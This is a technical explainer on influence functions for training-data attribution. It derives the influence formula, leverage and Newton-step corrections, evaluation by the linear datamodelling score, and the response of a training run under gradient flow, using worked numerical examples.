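# Influence functions for training-data attribution, and when a training run's response converges to them

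## The question of influence and the mathematics it needs

Training-data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. One of its oldest tools is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how far a single bad observation can pull an estimate. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly less, without retraining the model. The textbook derivation assumes that the training loss has one lowest point and that training finds it. Neural networks don't meet these assumptions, but researchers still use the formula on them, including on language models with as many as 52 billion parameters. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) offers a possible justification. It proves that if training settles down fast enough, a very long run's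 sensitivity to an example approaches the value given by the formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat.

### Leaving one example out

We can measure the effect of example k by training a model on all N examples, training again without k, and comparing the two models. We could compare their parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, but we usually care about one particular output, such as the loss on a test question or the margin by which a classifier prefers the right label. We call this output the measurement m, which is a function of θ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the influence of example k as m for the model trained on all N examples minus m for the model trained without k.

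The obstacle to measuring this directly is the number of training runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, count N + 1 runs to get the effect of every example, with one run on the full data and one for each deletion. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used 55,000 training images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a small dataset by modern standards, and even that would take 55,001 runs. The runs are independent, so a laboratory with enough computing power could do them in parallel and keep the models for later test questions. But runs on identical data also produce different models, because the starting point and the order of the data are random, and this variation can hide the usually small effect of one deletion. Estimating one example's effect to within an error σ takes on the order of 1/σ²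 runs, so halving the error takes four times as many.

Calculus would be cheaper, but an example is either in the training set or out of it, and a yes-or-no choice has no derivative. The standard move is to turn the switch into a dial. Write ℓ_n(θ) for the loss on example n, a number that is large when the model with parameters θ does badly on that example. Ordinary training tries to make the average loss small:

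L(θ) = (1/N) (ℓ_1(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ)).

Suppose we train on L − εℓ_k instead. Increasing ε from 0 to 1/N reduces the weight of example k from its full value to zero, leaving the other N − 1 losses divided by N. (Dividing by N − 1 would give their mean, but a constant factor does not move the minima.) The trained parameters θ are now a function of ε. If that function is smooth, its derivative at ε = 0 is the response, r. Removing the example should then change θ by about r/N, and change m by about (1/N)∇m·r, where ∇m is the list of derivatives of m with respect to each parameter.

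A small example shows the approximation's error. Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the model is a single number θ, and the loss on each data point y is ½(θ − y)². The best θ is the mean, 3. Reducing the 6's weight in the average loss from 1/3 to 1/3 − ε moves the best θ to (3 − 6ε)/(1 − ε), whose slope at ε = 0 is −3. Removing the 6 means setting ε = 1/3, so the predicted θ is 2, while the actual mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The error is large because the 6 is a third of the data. For a mean of N numbers, the predicted change is (N − 1)/N of the true change, so with a thousand data points the error is 0.1% of the true change.

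This report subtracts ε from an example's weight, whereas Koh and Liang add it, as do Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. In their version, removing an example means setting ε = −1/N, and the response has the opposite sign. A positive influence on test loss then means the example is harmful, because giving it more weight increases the test loss.

### Gradients, curvature and descent

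The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Practical training mostly uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch of examples.

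Where the gradient is zero, second derivatives are needed to distinguish a minimum from a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The Hessian H is the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of L with respect to θ_i and θ_j. For a smooth loss, H is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions v that H only scales, with Hv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along v. Moving a short distance s from a zero-gradient point along a unit eigenvector changes the loss by about ½λs².

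If every eigenvalue is positive, the point is a local minimum, meaning the loss is higher everywhere nearby. If any eigenvalue is negative, the point is not a minimum. For example, the Hessian of the loss ½(θ_1² − θ_2²) has eigenvalues 1 and −1 at the origin, which is a saddle point because the loss rises along one axis and falls along the other. If some eigenvalues are zero and the rest are positive, the Hessian can't determine whether the point is a minimum. The functions θ_1² + θ_2⁴ and θ_1² − θ_2⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, but the origin is a minimum of the first and a saddle point of the second. This case matters in practice because a large network can have many directions with zero or nearly zero curvature.

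Proofs about training are much easier when the steps are infinitely small. Gradient descent then becomes gradient flow, the smooth path that solves

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

For a one-parameter loss ½hθ² the flow is θ(t) = θ(0)e^(−ht), so the parameter decays toward zero at a rate equal to the curvature h, or stays fixed if h = 0. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh at every step. With h = 2, ten steps of size 0.1 leave 10.7 percent of the starting value, a hundred steps of size 0.01 leave 13.3 percent, and the flow at time 1 leaves 13.5 percent.

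### Flat directions and the pseudoinverse

The influence formula multiplies the gradient of the omitted example's loss by the inverse of the Hessian. A Hessian with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse, so the formula then needs a repair, which is easiest to see with two parameters.

If a model's output depends only on the sum θ_1 + θ_2, and its loss is L = ½(θ_1 + θ_2)², then every point on the line θ_1 + θ_2 = 0 is a minimum. A connected curve or surface of equally good minima like this one is called a minimum manifold. Gradient flow shrinks the sum and keeps the difference θ_1 − θ_2 fixed, so a run that starts at (3, 1) ends at (1, −1), and a run with a different starting point generally ends at a different point on the line.

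The Hessian of this loss is the two-by-two matrix whose four entries all equal 1. It multiplies (1, 1) by 2 and sends (1, −1) to zero. Those two directions split the plane:

- The column space of H is the set of all vectors that H can produce, here the multiples of (1, 1). The loss curves in this direction.
- The null space of H is the set of all vectors that H sends to zero, here the multiples of (1, −1). The second derivative of the loss is zero in this direction.

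For a symmetric matrix the two spaces are perpendicular, and every vector is the sum of one piece from each.

H can't be undone uniquely, because any x whose entries add up to 2 gives Hx = (2, 2), including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). The pseudoinverse H⁺ picks the shortest such x, which has no null-space component. It inverts each nonzero eigenvalue of H and leaves each zero as zero. Here the eigenvalue 2 becomes ½, so H⁺ = ¼H, the matrix with ¼ in every entry. H⁺ sends (2, 2) to (1, 1), and H sends (1, 1) back to (2, 2).

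No x satisfies Hx = (2, 0), because H only produces vectors with two equal entries. The vector (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the second piece lies in the null space of H. H⁺ discards that piece and maps (2, 0) to (½, ½). Applying H to the result gives (1, 1), the closest vector to (2, 0) that H can produce. The matrix P = HH⁺ is the projection onto the column space of H. In this example P = ½H, with ½ in every entry. It leaves (2, 2) unchanged and maps (2, 0) to (1, 1).

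If an example's loss depends only on θ_1 + θ_2, its gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), such as (2, 2), and the pseudoinverse handles it without discarding any part of it. If the example's loss depends only on θ_1, its gradient is a vector like (2, 0), which has a component along the valley floor, where L is constant.

A small change in a matrix can also cause a large jump in its pseudoinverse. Suppose the flat direction in the example were slightly curved, with eigenvalue 0.001 instead of 0. The matrix would then have a true inverse, which would send (2, 0) to (1000.5, −999.5) rather than (½, ½). The answer can therefore depend enormously on whether a curvature is exactly zero or just tiny, and the two are hard to tell apart on a computer.

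### Checking predictions against retraining

Any attribution method predicts what retraining would do. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) names the leave-one-out comparison and the linear datamodelling score (LDS) as two mainstream ways to test such predictions.

The leave-one-out comparison answers the original question directly, by retraining, for a sample of training examples. Koh and Liang took a logistic regression model (a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum), chose a test digit the model misclassified, and found the 500 training images with the largest predicted effect on the loss for that digit. They removed each image in turn, retrained, and plotted the actual change in loss against the predicted one. The two matched closely. A plot like this shows whether the predicted changes have the right size as well as the right order.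 However, removing one example changes the model so little that, in a network with noisy training, the noise can hide the effect.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the LDS, which removes many examples at once and assumes that their effects add up. Each training example gets a score for how much its presence raises the measurement; for an influence function, that score is −(1/N)∇m·r. Models are then retrained on random subsets of the training data, all of one size, often half of it. For each subset, the sum of its members' scores is compared with the measurement on the model retrained on that subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and measurements, that is, the correlation between their rankings, averaged over many test questions.

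Here is a toy case with one test question and four training examples, A, B, C and D, whose scores are 3, 1, 0 and −2. The outputs after retraining are invented.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| A, D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C, D | −2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The differences in rank are 0, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 2. For M subsets without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6S/(M(M² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences. Here M is 3 and S is 2, so the LDS is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

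Multiplying all four scores by a hundred leaves the LDS at 0.5. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a rank correlation stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions, so it cannot test whether the predicted changes have the right magnitude. A method can therefore have a perfect LDS even if every change it predicts has the wrong magnitude. The additivity assumption is also strong. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related examples often has a larger joint effect than the sum of its members' separate effects, and dropping half the data is a much larger change than an infinitesimal change in one example's weight.

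Three subsets are far too few, because with no ties the only possible scores are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Park and colleagues suggest 100 to 500 retrained models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets, retrains on each one with several random seeds, and treats the average output as the ground truth. Even then the score has biases. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show how to remove them in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*.

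One comes from using finitely many subsets. The correction uses Kendall's τ, the share of subset pairs that prediction and truth put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If ρ is the raw score, the unbiased estimate is ((M + 1)ρ − 3τ)/(M − 2). In the toy case, τ is 1/3 and the corrected score is (2 − 1)/1 = 1, a perfect score even though the method put one pair in the wrong order. An unbiased estimate is right on average, but a single estimate from three subsets can be far off. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, the corrected score with 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected score with 96.

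The other bias comes from training noise, which pulls the score toward zero. If λ is the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, then averaging over R seeds divides the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by √(1 + λ/R). Vary and colleagues estimate λ at 3.43 for the median test image on CIFAR-10. At that level, a perfect attribution method tested with five seeds per subset would reach a correlation of only about 0.77. Their own reference scores for CIFAR-10 use 300 subsets with 40 seeds each, or 12,000 training runs of a small image classifier.

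## The influence formula at a single minimum

### From robust statistics to machine learning

Statisticians first used influence functions to test estimators such as the mean and the median. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the whole distribution of the data and studied what is essentially its first derivative. If a small share t of the data is replaced with copies of a value x, the derivative at x is the change in the estimate divided by t, in the limit as t goes to zero. A mean of μ becomes (1 − t)μ + tx, so its derivative is x − μ. This is unbounded, so a single extreme observation can move the mean by any amount. The median is safer because once x is above it, increasing x further has no effect.

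Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, asked instead which observation matters most in one particular regression. Cook's measure deletes an observation and compares the resulting change in the fitted coefficients with their statistical uncertainty. The most influential observation is not necessarily the one that fits worst. In one test case, which used economic figures for 1947 to 1962 to explain total employment, 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error. But the most influential year was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, and deleting it moved the coefficients to the edge of their 35% confidence region.

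*Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) brought the two lines of work together. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) credits Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work with the closed formula that machine learning now uses. These were tools for small problems. The 1980 paper worked with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought the formula to machine learning in 2017, using a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters.

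### Deriving the formula

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the individual examples sum to zero. Reducing one example's weight makes the sum nonzero, so the parameters have to move until it is zero again. The influence formula gives the size and direction of that move.

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise L, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise L − εℓ_k, so that θ(0) = θ̂. If the losses are differentiable, the gradient at a minimum is zero (unless the minimum sits on the edge of the allowed region), so

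∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓ_k(θ(ε)) = 0.

This first-order condition assumes that training runs all the way to a minimum. If training stops early, the gradient isn't zero.

The response r is the slope of θ(ε) at ε = 0, so θ(ε) must be differentiable there. The implicit function theorem guarantees this under two conditions. First, the left-hand side of the equation must be continuously differentiable in θ and ε, so the losses need continuous second derivatives. Second, its derivative with respect to θ at θ̂ and ε = 0, which is the Hessian H, must be invertible. If both conditions hold, the equation has exactly one solution near θ̂ for every small ε, and that solution is continuously differentiable in ε.

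We can now differentiate the equation with respect to ε. Writing θ′ for the derivative of θ(ε), the chain rule gives

∇²L(θ(ε))θ′(ε) − ∇ℓ_k(θ(ε)) − ε∇²ℓ_k(θ(ε))θ′(ε) = 0.

At ε = 0 the last term vanishes and what remains is Hr = ∇ℓ_k(θ̂). Multiplying by the inverse of H gives the influence formula:

r = H⁻¹∇ℓ_k(θ̂).

One more assumption connects r to retraining. The theorem describes only the solution near θ̂, and a retrained model will match that solution only if training cannot end at a different one. Koh and Liang assume that the loss is strictly convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph. Such a loss has at most one minimum. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the formula needs a different justification for them.

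Strict convexity does not make H invertible, so invertibility has to be a separate assumption. The loss θ⁴/4 is strictly convex, but its second derivative at the minimum, θ = 0, is zero. Suppose ℓ_k equals θ near zero. Then L − εℓ_k is θ⁴/4 − εθ, and its minimum is at the cube root of ε. The cube root has a vertical tangent at ε = 0, so the response doesn't exist, even though the loss has a single minimum for every value of ε.

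Koh and Liang also tried a loss without the required second derivatives. They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose hinge loss falls in a straight line to zero and then stays there. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so H doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink. The influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. They then kept the trained model but computed the influences with a close, smooth approximation of the hinge loss. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

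The inverse Hessian measures what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. The parameters need to move only a short way to rebalance the gradients where the loss curves steeply, but a long way where it is nearly flat. Koh and Liang showed the effect of H⁻¹ with a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using a 7 as the test image. When they left H⁻¹ out of the formula, every training 7 appeared helpful and every training 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative. When they included it, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful. In this model, the other factor, ∇ℓ_k, is small for examples that the model fits well, so poorly fitted examples get more influence.

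### From parameters to outputs

Putting the influence formula into the predicted effect of a removal on a measurement m gives

change in m ≈ (1/N)∇mᵀr = (1/N)∇mᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ_k.

Because H is symmetric, we can compute H⁻¹∇m once for each test question and then take its dot product with each training example's gradient. Scoring another training example requires only its gradient and a dot product.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 9, the squared loss from the earlier example of a mean is lowest at θ = 4. The second derivative of each number's loss is 1, so H = 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5. The response is therefore −5, and the formula predicts that removing the 9 will move the mean by −5/3, to about 2.33. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5.

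The output version can be further off, because it also replaces m with a straight line. Let m be the loss on a test value of 3, which is ½(θ − 3)². At θ = 4 the loss is 0.5 and its slope is 1, so the predicted change is −5/3, which would make the loss negative, an impossible value. The true loss at θ = 1.5 is 1.125, an increase of 0.625. Even multiplying the exact parameter change of −2.5 by the slope would wrongly predict a decrease, because the parameter passes the minimum of the test loss at θ = 3 and the loss then rises. Evaluating m at the predicted parameters avoids the straight-line approximation of m, but the predicted effects of different examples are then no longer additive.

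### Signs and scale factors

Papers that upweight an example get the opposite sign because their first-order condition is ∇L + ε∇ℓ_k = 0, and differentiating it gives −H⁻¹∇ℓ_k. Both conventions give the same prediction for a removal. For the 9, the upweighting derivative is +5, and multiplying it by ε = −1/3 again gives a predicted change of −5/3.

Fisher and colleagues minimise the mixture (1 − ε)L + εℓ_k, which is closer to Hampel's definition. This reduces the weight of the whole dataset as it adds weight to one point. Differentiating the first-order condition produces an extra term, −∇L(θ̂), which is zero because θ̂ is a minimum of L, so the result is again −H⁻¹∇ℓ_k.

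Two papers can upweight examples in the same way and still report scores with opposite signs. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) upweights each training example, differentiates the loss on the model's predicted label, and negates the result. A positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. In Koh and Liang's convention, the same example has a negative influence on the loss. The paper also standardises the scores, which subtracts their average. At an exact minimum of an unregularised loss, this subtraction has no effect because the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. For the examples 1, 2 and 9, the gradients are 3, 2 and −5. Away from a minimum, the subtraction could change the sign of a small score.

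Some papers also sum the losses instead of averaging them. The Hessian of the sum is N times the Hessian of the average, so H⁻¹∇ℓ_k is N times smaller and already gives the predicted effect of removing example k, without another factor of 1/N.

### The missing factor and leverage

For the mean, the true change of −2.5 is 1.5 times the predicted −5/3. In linear regression, we can compute the corresponding factor exactly.

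Suppose the model predicts x·θ for an input x, and the loss is half the squared error. Let e_k = x_k·θ̂ − y_k be the error on example k, so the gradient of that example's loss at θ̂ is e_k x_k. Let A be the sum of xxᵀ over all examples, which equals NH. The predicted change in θ is then A⁻¹x_k e_k.

For the true change δ, we need the minimum of the loss without example k. At θ̂ the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so those of the remaining examples add up to −e_k x_k. Their Hessian is A − x_k x_kᵀ and doesn't depend on θ. The gradient at θ̂ + δ is therefore zero when

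(A − x_k x_kᵀ)δ = e_k x_k.

To solve this, try the vector u = A⁻¹x_k. Multiplying it by the matrix on the left gives x_k − x_k(x_kᵀA⁻¹x_k), which is (1 − h)x_k if we define

h = x_kᵀA⁻¹x_k.

So δ = e_k u/(1 − h), which is the influence function's prediction divided by 1 − h. Cook used this identity to find the effect of deleting each data point while fitting the regression only once.

The number h is the leverage of example k, which depends on the inputs but not the labels and lies between 0 and 1. It is large when few other examples resemble x_k. The N leverages add up to the number of parameters, so their average is the number of parameters divided by N. For the mean of three numbers, every leverage is 1/3, so the missing factor is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. Because the factor is never below 1, the influence function underestimates how far the parameters of a linear regression move, and the underestimate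 is worst when the number of parameters is large relative to N.

By the same algebra, removing a fraction s of an example's weight moves the parameters by e_k u · s/(1 − sh), where s = 0 keeps the example and s = 1 deletes it. The influence function is the linear approximation to this movement at s = 0. When h is small, the movement is nearly proportional to s, but when h is close to 1, most of it happens as s approaches 1.

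Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, compared two observations that move the fitted values equally far when deleted, one with leverage 0.95 and a small residual, the other with leverage 0.01 and a large residual. Halving an observation's weight produces 49.7% of the parameter movement caused by deleting it for the low-leverage observation, but only 4.8% for the high-leverage one. Cook measured sensitivity to small changes in weight by the curvature of a graph, which is 6.9 for the low-leverage observation and 0.02 for the high-leverage one. An influence function would capture 99% of the movement for the low-leverage observation and 5% for the high-leverage one, and so would rank them far apart.

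Cook accepted both rankings. The slope is the relevant quantity when an observation may be somewhat noisier than the rest, and by that measure the high-leverage observation could have ten times the variance of the others without serious consequences. If the observation may instead be a gross error that doesn't belong in the data, deletion is the relevant comparison. Training-data attribution usually concerns deletion.

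### Newton steps and rescaled influence functions

The factor 1/(1 − h) disappears from Koh and Liang's derivation when they keep only the terms proportional to ε. Before that step, the Hessian in their expression includes the change in the example's weight. The step replaces that Hessian with the original one. This is exact for an infinitesimal ε, but for a removal it leaves the deleted example's curvature in the matrix.

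Newton's method replaces a loss with its quadratic approximation at the current point and jumps to the minimum of that approximation. If we start at θ̂ and apply it to the loss without a set T of examples, the step is the inverse Hessian of the remaining examples' summed loss multiplied by the summed gradient of the removed ones. The influence function uses the same gradient but the Hessian of all the examples, so it omits the correction to the Hessian for removing T. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that a Newton step is exact when the loss is quadratic. For other losses it has some error, because the Hessian changes as the parameters move.

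However, each new set T requires a new inverse, and the effect of removing a set is no longer the sum of the effects of removing its examples separately. As a compromise, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, take the Newton step for removing each example alone and add these steps together. In logistic regression this means dividing each influence by 1 − h, where h is now ŷ(1 − ŷ)xᵀA⁻¹x, ŷ is the predicted probability and A is the Hessian of the summed loss. One inverse of A is enough for all the examples.

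They tested the method on logistic regression with features from images, sound and text, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training set at a time and retraining to get the true effect. The influence function usually underestimated the change, while the rescaled version was usually close to it. On a dataset of film reviews with 512 features, the two methods agreed when there were many more reviews than features, and the influence function became less accurate as the researchers discarded reviews. On a set of 1,800 dog and fish images with 2,048 features, the influence function was accurate only under strong regularisation, an added penalty on large parameters. The rescaled version also had visible errors on the sound data and on some versions of the film review data.

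These results also help explain why influence functions often rank sets of examples correctly while getting the sizes of their effects wrong. If most examples have similar leverage, dividing by 1 − h increases all the predictions by about the same factor and keeps their order. The ranking fails when leverages differ a lot. On a task of telling cats from dogs, sets that the researchers chose by different rules had very different ratios of true to predicted effect, and the influence function put them in the wrong order. When the researchers planted mislabelled images in a training set of cars and trucks, the influence function underestimated how much these images had changed the model, which is a serious problem in a tool for finding corrupted data.

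Adding up the effects of single removals still doesn't account for how removing many examples shrinks the whole Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) correct for this by multiplying the sum by N/(N − K), where K is the number of removed examples, and call the result a doubly rescaled influence function. The effect of each correction is easy to see for the mean, because every quantity has a simple formula.

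| Method | Remove 9 from {1, 2, 9} | Remove 2 and 9 | Share of the true change when removing 500 of 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −1.67 | −1 | 50% |
| Rescaled | −2.5 | −1.5 | 50.05% |
| Doubly rescaled | −3.75 | −4.5 | 100.1% |
| Newton step | −2.5 | −3 | 100% |
| Retraining | −2.5 | −3 | 100% |

The double correction overshoots with three numbers, where it partly counts the same thing twice, but it is almost exact with a thousand. Each leverage is then 0.001, so the single-example correction does almost nothing, and nearly all of the error comes from removing half the data. This error doesn't affect the linear datamodelling score, because N/(N − K) is the same for all of the score's equal-sized subsets.

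Rubinstein and Hopkins prove error rates for removing one example from a logistic regression with normally distributed inputs. The Newton step's error is on the order of d/N² for d parameters, and the influence function differs from the Newton step by about d^(3/2)/N², so the influence function's error is roughly √d times larger. These rates ignore logarithmic factors and assume that d is much smaller than √N. The removal itself moves the parameters by about √d/N, so the influence function's relative error is about d/N, the same as the average leverage in linear regression. The missing factor therefore matters little in a well-specified problem with far more examples than parameters.

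Earlier proofs required strong curvature everywhere, which logistic regression lacks because its curvature approaches zero as the parameters grow. The 2026 theorem requires only curvature near the end of the Newton step and a Hessian that changes slowly along the step. Under these conditions, the loss on the remaining data has a local minimum nearby. Retraining would find this minimum if the loss is convex, but the theorem doesn't establish that it would if the loss is non-convex.

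### A model that fits its data exactly

A leverage of 1 makes the correction factor infinite. An example has leverage 1 when it is the only one that determines the parameters along some direction, as in the following model with two examples.

A linear model predicts x·θ and is trained on two examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and labels 1 and 3. The loss on each example is half the squared error. Only θ = (1, 2) fits both labels exactly. The Hessian of the average loss is half the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which is invertible. The loss is smooth and strictly convex, and gradient flow from θ = (0, 0) converges to its single minimum, so every assumption in the derivation holds.

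The model makes no error on the example with input (1, 1), so the gradient of that example's loss is zero at (1, 2). The response is H⁻¹ times zero, so it is also zero. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the example will not change the parameters or any output.

If we remove it and train again from (0, 0), the remaining loss is ½(θ_1 − 1)², whose gradient has no component along θ_2. Gradient flow takes θ_1 to 1 and leaves θ_2 at 0, so the parameters end at (1, 0) instead of (1, 2). The prediction for the input (1, 1) drops from 3 to 1.

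The derivative is correct. For any ε below 1/2, the example still has positive weight, so the only way to minimise the loss is to fit both labels. θ(ε) therefore stays at (1, 2), and its derivative is zero. At ε = 1/2 the weight reaches zero, and (1, 2) is no longer the only minimum. Higher derivatives would not help either, because all the derivatives of a constant are zero.

The corrections from the previous section also fail. A⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the removed example has leverage 1 and its rescaled influence is 0/0. Cook warned in 1977 that in this case, where the remaining inputs no longer determine all the coefficients, the estimate after deletion is essentially undefined. A Newton step computed with the pseudoinverse leaves the parameters at (1, 2), because the remaining loss already has zero gradient there.

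Adding a small penalty, 0.005(θ_1² + θ_2²), to the summed loss of the two examples makes every quantity well defined again, but the influence function is still inaccurate. The penalty stays in place when an example is removed. Training on both examples now gives parameters of about (1.010, 1.971), with an error of −0.0197 on the example with input (1, 1). The influence function predicts that removing this example will change θ_2 by −0.019, but the true change is −1.971, about 102 times as large. The example's leverage h is 0.9902, and dividing the predicted change by 1 − h gives the true change exactly. An example can therefore have a tiny gradient because the model already fits it, even when it is the only reason a parameter has the value it does.

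A correct derivative may therefore fail to predict the effect of removing an example. The derivative describes the effect of slightly reducing the example's weight, and a model with enough parameters can keep fitting the example at any positive weight. In the version without a penalty, the effect of removal depends on the training run as well as the loss, because every point with θ_1 = 1 is a minimum once the example is gone. Retraining from (0, 0) leads to (1, 0), retraining from (0, 5) leads to (1, 5), and continuing from the trained model leaves it at (1, 2).

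## The response of a training run

An influence function measures how a minimum moves. But training may stop before it reaches a minimum, and when a loss has many minima, the starting point helps determine which one training finds. We can deal with both problems by differentiating the training procedure instead. If the starting point and the sequence of batches stay fixed, a run's final parameters depend only on the example weights. The derivative of these parameters with respect to ε at ε = 0 is the response of the run. Unrolled differentiation computes it by applying the chain rule to every step of training.

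*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) was an early application of this idea to stochastic gradient descent. It compares an ordinary run with a counterfactual run that has the same starting point and batches but skips one example wherever it occurs. We can take the difference between the two runs' parameters at any step, so the model doesn't have to be at a minimum. The result applies only to that run, because a different shuffle of the data would change it.

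### The recursion

At step t, stochastic gradient descent subtracts the step size η_t times the average gradient of a batch of B examples. Reducing example k's weight from 1/N to 1/N − ε multiplies its gradient by 1 − Nε whenever it is in the batch. Let δ_t be 1 if example k is in batch t and 0 if it isn't, and let L_t be the average loss on that batch. The step becomes

θ_{t+1}(ε) = θ_t(ε) − η_t∇L_t(θ_t(ε)) + ε(η_t N/B)δ_t∇ℓ_k(θ_t(ε)).

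Differentiating at ε = 0, and writing H_t for the Hessian of L_t at θ_t, gives

r_{t+1} = (I − η_t H_t)r_t + (η_t N/B)δ_t∇ℓ_k(θ_t).

The recursion starts from r_0 = 0, because ε doesn't affect the starting point. Each step multiplies the old response by I − η_t H_t, since a change in the parameters also changes the gradient the step uses. If example k is in the batch, the step also adds a multiple of that example's gradient. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the same recursion but scale ε so that ε = 1 removes the example, which makes their response N times smaller.

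We can follow the recursion by hand for the numbers 1, 2 and 9, using batches of one number, a step size of ½ and a starting point of θ = 0. Each step moves θ halfway to the number in the batch and halves the existing response. In the order 9, 1, 2, the first step sets r to ½ × 3 × (0 − 9) = −13.5, and the next two steps halve it twice, to −3.375. The predicted effect of removing the 9 is a third of that, −1.125. In the order 1, 2, 9, θ is 1.25 before the last step, which sets r to ½ × 3 × (1.25 − 9) = −11.625. No later step halves r, so the predicted effect is −3.875.

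Both predictions are exact, because the curvature is constant and the 9 occurs only once, which makes the final θ a linear function of ε. The full runs end at 2.375 and 5.125, and skipping the 9 gives 1.25 in either case. The influence function predicts −5/3 for both orders, since its prediction doesn't depend on the order. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists sensitivity to batch order and not needing a converged model among the advantages of unrolled differentiation. The method can also account for a changing learning rate or a second stage of training on different data.

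### The response equation

When the steps are very small, θ barely moves while many batches go by, so we can replace the batch quantities with their averages. Example k is in a fraction B/N of the batches on average, which cancels the factor N/B. Dividing the change in r by the step size then gives a differential equation:

dr/dt = −H(θ(t))r + ∇ℓ_k(θ(t)), with r(0) = 0.

Differentiating gradient flow on L − εℓ_k with respect to ε leads to the same equation.

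If two runs start from the same point, one training on L and the other on L − εℓ_k for a tiny ε, the gap between them is about εr. The term ∇ℓ_k(θ(t)) opens the gap, because the second run gives slightly less weight to example k. The term −H(θ(t))r describes how further training changes an existing gap. Where the loss curves upward, both runs move toward the same minimum and the gap shrinks. In a flat direction the gap persists. Where the curvature is negative, the runs move apart and the gap can grow exponentially. If the curvature h is positive and constant and the example's gradient is a constant g, the two terms balance at r = g/h, which is the influence formula in one dimension.

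Negative curvature also weakens the guarantees for predicting the effect of fully removing an example. Hara and colleagues bound the error of the first-order estimate, and their bound does not grow with the length of the run when every example's loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature stays above some positive number. For non-convex losses, with a step size proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, the bound grows exponentially in √T. This is a worst-case bound and a poor guide to the error for a typical network.

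### A run that overshoots

Suppose gradient flow fits the mean of 1, 2 and 9, starting from θ = 0. The Hessian is 1, so θ(t) = 4(1 − e^(−t)), and the gradient of the loss on the 9 is θ(t) − 9 = −5 − 4e^(−t). The response equation is then

dr/dt = −r − 5 − 4e^(−t),

and its solution is

r(t) = −5(1 − e^(−t)) − 4te^(−t).

The response passes its final value of −5 at t = 1.25, reaches −5.42 at t = 2.25, and then returns to −5. An example can therefore have more influence on a run that stops early than on one that converges. The table compares r/3, the predicted effect of removing the 9, with the true effect on a run of the same length. Values are rounded.

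| Time | θ with all three numbers | θ without the 9 | True change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 0.43 | −1.15 | −1.06 |
| 1 | 2.53 | 0.73 | −1.80 | −1.54 |
| 2.25 | 3.58 | 1.17 | −2.41 | −1.81 |
| 5 | 3.97 | 1.45 | −2.53 | −1.70 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 1.50 | −2.50 | −1.67 |

The true change also overshoots slightly, so the overshoot is real. Downweighting the 9 moves the minimum, which produces the first term of r(t). It also reduces the curvature of the loss from 1 to 1 − ε, which slows training and produces the second term. Multiplying the loss by a constant changes how far a run gets in a given time but doesn't move the minimum, so rescaling the weights to add up to 1 again would remove only the slowdown. The response would then be −5(1 − e^(−t)), which never passes −5.

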